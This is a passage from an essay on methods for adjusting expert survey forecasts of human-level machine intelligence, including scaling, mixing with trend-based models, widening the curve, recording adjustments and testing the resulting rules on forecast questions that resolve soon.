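If AI has met milestones faster than researchers forecast, the reader can shorten the wait for HLMI in proportion. Say that milestones took 0.6 of the forecast time. The reader doubts that HLMI will follow the milestones exactly and applies half of the correction, which is a shrinkage factor of 0.5. The multiplier for the remaining wait is then

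1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

Most people would multiply the time left until the survey's date of 2047 by 0.8. At the end of 2026, that shortens the wait from 21 years to about 17, which gives 2043. This leaves out the adjustment for the years that have passed without the forecast AI arriving. Making that adjustment first moves the survey's date to 2050, and scaling then shortens the wait from 24 years to about 19, which gives 2045. Scaling the whole wait from 2023 first and adjusting afterwards gives 2046, so the order changes the result by only a year as long as both steps happen.

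The chance of HLMI by 2030 rises only from 13% to 16%. Scaling from the present also keeps all the probability in the future, whereas moving the whole curve earlier by a fixed number of years would put some of it in the past.

The table shows the median for other values of the two assumed inputs, always starting from 2050.

| Actual wait as a share of the forecast wait | A quarter of the correction | Half | All of it |
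|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2046 | 2043 | 2036 |
| 0.6 | 2048 | 2045 | 2040 |
| 1.0 | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |
| 1.3 | 2052 | 2054 | 2057 |

The value of 0.6 therefore needs some support. One tempting way to get it is to take the milestones that AI has met and average how long they took. This leaves out the milestones that are running late. If AI has a constant chance per year of meeting each milestone, a better estimate of the ratio is

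c = ln 2 × (sum of elapsed time ÷ forecast wait, over all milestones) / (number of milestones met)

Elapsed time runs from the survey until AI met the milestone, or until now if the milestone is still open. Suppose researchers forecast a wait of 10 years for each of ten milestones, and after six years AI has met four of them, in years 3, 4, 5 and 6. Those four took 0.45 of the forecast time on average. The ratios of elapsed to forecast time add up to 1.8 for those four and 3.6 for the six open milestones, or 5.4 in total, so c is 0.693 × 5.4 / 4, or about 0.94. The forecasts were nearly right, but a reader who looked only at the four milestones AI had met would have cut the forecast wait by more than half.

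The choice of milestones matters as much. Judged by Levermore's assessments of the 2016 list, dividing every wait by 1.5 made forecasts slightly more accurate for language and code but much less accurate for games and robots. Over the whole list, no single multiplier was clearly more accurate than a multiplier of 1, which would leave the median at 2050. Someone who uses 0.6 is therefore relying mostly on computer-based milestones. Since HLMI includes physical work, applying the whole correction would be hard to defend.

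Scaling also fails if the surprise came from a one-time jump, because a jump shortens long and short waits by the same number of years.

### Mixing in a trend-based forecast

The survey has no information from after October 2023, but a model fitted to recent trends does. The reader can combine the two by taking a weighted average of their probabilities for each year:

H(t) = (1 − w) × F₂₆(t) + w × G(t)

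Here G is the trend-based curve and w is its weight. The hard part is finding a G that forecasts the same event as the survey.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a simple model of when AI could replace a leading company's programmers. It has three inputs: how much AI speeds up the company's programmers now, how fast that speedup is growing, and how large it has to get. Kokotajlo's median values were a current speedup of 2 times, with the amount above 1 doubling every 5 months, and a target of 20 times. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model gives May 2028.

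Each input is a judgment based on conflicting evidence. METR's study of programmers found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 times on average. The model gives May 2029 with a present speedup of 1.2 times and September 2027 with 4 times. The staff surveys also imply that the excess doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because one Anthropic model had been above the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5, partly in deference to colleagues who expected slower growth.

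Even the latest of these dates is for programming only. To get a date for HLMI, the reader has to add the time until machines can do everything else, including surgery and plumbing, which the model doesn't estimate. Assuming six more years gives a median of 2034, and the reader might put the chance at 25% by 2030 and 75% by 2042. The table mixes that curve with the survey and repeats the calculation with 15 years instead of six.

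| Forecast | Chance of HLMI by 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, empty years removed | 13% | 2050 |
| 25% trend-based, 6 years | 16% | 2043 |
| 50% trend-based, 6 years | 19% | 2039 |
| Trend-based alone, 6 years | 25% | 2034 |
| 25% trend-based, 15 years | 12% | 2048 |
| 50% trend-based, 15 years | 10% | 2046 |
| Trend-based alone, 15 years | 8% | 2043 |

With the longer delay, mixing moves the median earlier but lowers the chance of HLMI by 2030. The chance by 2030 falls because the survey aggregate includes some researchers who thought HLMI was almost here, while a model that adds 15 years to the date coding is automated gives HLMI little chance of arriving in the next four years. So a reader can be right to move the median earlier while lowering the probability for 2030.

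Mixing probabilities also gives a different median from averaging dates. The midpoint of 2034 and 2050 is 2042, but the equal mix has its median in 2039, because the trend-based curve is much steeper in the 2030s than the survey's and so affects the median more.

The main weakness of mixing in a trend-based forecast is that the trend-based forecast can change quickly. In November, Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of forecasting when AI would be better than a company's best human researchers. A version of their model restricted to match METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027, and a simple extrapolation of staff members' estimates of their own speedup gave mid-2028. A mix made in August would have needed redoing within three months. Scaling the mixed forecast for faster progress would also be a mistake, because the trend already includes that progress.

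The group's August forecasts also assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as technically feasible. The survey question made a similar but weaker assumption, that there would be no major negative disruption to science. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI development, the trend-based curve will be too early, and giving it more weight will make the mix less accurate.

Equal weights are a reasonable default for two forecasts with no track record, and Blattberg and Hoch found that they worked well in business. But the managers in that study were forecasting the same quantity as the model, whereas here the reader had to guess how long it would take to get from automated coding to HLMI. That guess is a reason to put less than half the weight on the trend-based curve.

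### Averaging two dates

The quickest method is to average the reader's own median with the survey's, which doesn't require a curve. If the reader's median is 2035 and the survey's is 2050, the average is 2042 or 2043. Putting 30% of the weight on the reader's date gives 2045 or 2046, and putting 70% on it gives 2039 or 2040.

As with the demand planners, this only works if the reader's date is independent of the survey's. Otherwise it just halves an adjustment the reader has already made. To get an independent date, the reader would have to write one down before looking at the survey, and few people who cite the survey have done that.

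Dates also can't represent the view that HLMI may never arrive. Someone who gives it a 45% chance of ever happening has no median date to average. Averaging probabilities for a fixed year avoids this problem. The survey's figure for HLMI by 2040, after removing the empty years, is 36%, so a reader who puts the chance at 60% would get an average of 48%.

Nigel Harvey writes in Foresight that judgmental adjustments tend to do better when forecasters know the field and when they have information that the statistical forecast lacks. He also recommends breaking the problem into parts and having more than one person estimate the size of the adjustment. For HLMI, two people could separately estimate the chance that AI can do all computer-based work by 2040 and the chance that, if so, it can also do the physical work. Each would multiply their own two numbers, and they would average the results.

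With the inputs assumed here, the three methods give medians between 2039 and 2045. They agree on the direction partly because all the inputs reflect the assumption that the survey's dates are too late. The choice of baseline matters more than the choice of method. Scaling Adamczewski's pooled median of 2073 by the same 0.8 gives 2064, about 20 years later than scaling the HLMI median does. These dates shouldn't be treated as very precise. AI Impacts says in its FAQ on the survey that the forecasts often call for more dedicated analysis rather than action based on the exact numbers.

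### Widening the curve

Moving the median means choosing between earlier and later, and past milestones give only mixed support for either. By 2023, AI was behind the 2016 forecasts for games and robots and ahead of them elsewhere, and the two errors nearly cancelled. A reader who doesn't know which group HLMI will resemble should conclude from this that the forecasts were too confident, and give more probability to both early and late dates.

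One way to do this is to assume the remaining wait is equally likely to be half or twice as long as the survey implies, and average the two curves. The table compares the result with scaling.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, empty years removed | 13% | 36% | 78% | 2050 |
| Remaining wait scaled by 0.8 | 16% | 41% | 83% | 2045 |
| Wait halved or doubled | 15% | 38% | 76% | 2050 |

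The wider curve gives nearly the same chance of HLMI by 2030 as the scaled one but keeps the survey's median. A reader who mainly cares about being prepared by 2030 therefore gets most of the benefit of scaling without claiming that the survey was wrong about 2050. The changes are small because the survey curve was already very wide.

Widening a forecast's range matters much more when the range is narrow. In August, three members of the AI Futures Project gave medians within 26 months of each other for the date when AI could replace a company's programmers. But the dates by which they were 90% sure this would be possible were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Brendan Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. Quoting only the medians would suggest that the group mostly agrees. Even Kokotajlo's model had rated METR's November estimate of AI's effect on the pace of research as very unlikely.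 His median may have been about right, but his range for the speed of research was too narrow.

A curve widened until it gives a fair amount of probability to every decade is hard to prove wrong and of little help to anyone planning. If the evidence points in one direction, as it does for forecasts of mathematics benchmarks, shifting the curve would improve accuracy more than widening it.

### Writing the adjustment down

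People tend to remember their past forecasts as more accurate than they were, so a reader who wants to learn from an adjustment should record it before acting on it. The entry for the case above might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | December 5, 2026 |
| Baseline | 2023 survey with empty years removed: 13% by 2030, median 2050 |
| Adjusted forecast | 16% by 2030, median 2045 |
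| Reason | AI met computer-based milestones in about 0.6 of the forecast time; half of that applied |
| News already counted | Everything up to the date above, including the Navier-Stokes proof |
| Rule to test | Progress on AI questions will be 1.25 times as fast as forecast |
| Grounds for dropping it | The rule makes forecasts for the end of 2027 worse on average |

The row on news prevents double counting when the next survey comes out. The rule matters most for checking, because nobody can score the HLMI date for years, but other forecasts will resolve soon. If something takes 0.8 times as long as forecast, progress was 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, times as fast as forecast.

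In a laboratory experiment reported in Paul Goodwin's *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), people who had to give a reason before changing a statistical forecast made fewer harmful changes. This fits the evidence from the four companies, where many small changes had no good reason behind them. But such experiments use made-up sales series, and people who follow AI news can always find a reason to shift a forecast. A more useful entry names the survey question whose answer the news would have changed and gives the size of the change. A reason like "AI is moving fast" can't be checked afterwards, because it would justify any shift.

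The reader should also decide in advance who will judge the outcomes. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Lifland committed to staying anonymous on the public ranking in AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, because he decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method. A reader who judges their own milestones has the same conflict of interest, which matters most when the milestones are vague, as the disputes over Levermore's verdicts showed.

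The same survey shows why the date of a forecast should be recorded. Kokotajlo ranked 41st of 413 overall, but 8th among the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Two of his colleagues ranked 10th and 16th overall, and 8th and 14th among the 275 who answered after the announcement and had seen the result. Kokotajlo looks clearly worse than his colleagues in the overall ranking, but most of that difference may be because he answered before the announcement.

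### Testing the rule on questions that resolve soon

The rule is to assume that AI will progress 1.25 times as fast as forecast. Applying it to old forecasts shows how the arithmetic works, but a real test needs questions whose answers the reader doesn't know. The table shows the rule applied to the AI Digest group's median forecasts for the end of 2025, using the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Each shifted forecast adds a quarter to the gain the group expected over the year.

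| Measure | Group's forecast | Shifted forecast | Result | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.13 | −0.07 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 96% | 80.9% | −8.3 points |
| Cybench | 62% | 69% | 82% | +6.8 points |
| OSWorld | 60% | 69% | 72.6% | +8.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 50% | 40.7% | −8.1 points |
| AI company revenue | $16 billion | $18.8 billion | $30.4 billion | +$2.8 billion |

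The last column is the forecast value added for each question. The shift helped on three questions and hurt on three. Over the four questions measured in percentages, the average miss rose from 10.1 points to 10.3, so the forecast value added was about −0.2 points. But the mean squared error fell by 18%, because the shift reduced the one very large miss, on Cybench. A reader who picks the error measure after seeing these results can conclude either that the shift helped or that it hurt, so the choice of measure also belongs in the record.

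By the formula given earlier, the best shrinkage factor for these four measures is 0.69, but it falls to 0.25 without Cybench. With so few questions, whether the reader should apply most of the shift or only a quarter of it depends on a single result.

The next round of questions is already open. In spring 2026, the experts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expected the longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. If growth is 1.25 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, the forecast becomes 1.5 × (3.4 / 1.5)^1.25, or about 4.2 hours. The shifted forecast will be closer if the result is above 3.8 hours, the midpoint between the two. If the result is the 6 hours that Todd thought likely in October, the shift reduces the error from 2.6 hours to 1.8. But this question is a weak test, because by December the reader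 knows most of what happened this year.

Forecasts for 2027 make better tests, and the reader should include some they would prefer to leave out. LEAP's experts expected self-driving cars to provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from about 0.3% in late 2024. If the share grows by a constant factor each year, the same rule raises 7% to about 15%. Someone who finds 15% absurd doesn't really believe the rule covers physical work, so they shouldn't apply it to the physical part of HLMI either.

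Fildes and colleagues also point out that adjusting forecasts takes time and money. A rule that leaves accuracy about the same (a forecast value added of about zero) is therefore slightly worse than no rule.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the rule really does bring a forecast closer to the result 65% of the time, while a useless rule would do so 50% of the time. The usual standard for telling the two apart is a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding one that exists. The number of resolved questions needed is then

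n = ( (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) )²

where p is the true success rate. For p = 0.65, the top line is 0.98 + 0.40 = 1.38. Dividing by 0.15 gives 9.2, and squaring that gives 85.

| True success rate | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 75% | 29 |

In the companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied, planners made this many forecasts in an afternoon. For AI, that number is more than twice the 39 milestones in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), many of which won't resolve for a decade or more. With 20 questions, a rule that works 65% of the time would pass the test about a quarter of the time, so most rules that good would appear not to help.

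Asking more people doesn't help, because the number of questions stays the same. More than 400 people took part in the 2025 survey, but Epoch AI still couldn't tell whether those who expected HLMI by 2030 were more or less accurate than the rest.

The figure of 85 also assumes that the questions are independent, and AI questions aren't. One good model can raise the scores on five benchmarks in a week. If n questions have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth about

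n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 85 questions are worth about nine, and no number of questions is worth more than ten. More benchmarks from the same year therefore add very little. It is better to spread the questions over several years and over areas that have little to do with each other, such as mathematics, revenue, robots and drug development.

Counting successes is also the wrong test for unlikely events. Suppose 20 of every 100 events in some group will happen, and a reader raises the baseline forecast for each from 10% to 20%. The adjustment is exactly right, but it worsens the score on the 80 events that don't happen and improves it on the other 20. A reader who counts successes would conclude that the rule fails 80% of the time, even though the average Brier score improves from 0.17 to 0.16. That gain is small compared with the variation between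 questions, so detecting it to the same standard would take about 500 questions. Anyone who raises the chance of HLMI by 2030 from 13% to 16% has the same problem, because no list of AI questions is that long.

A short record can be enough to show that a rule for shifting forecasts is bad. A rule that helps half of the time would help on at most one of ten independent questions only about 1% of the time. So a reader whose shifts have failed on nine out of ten questions can stop making them, even though it would take a much longer record to show that a better rule works.
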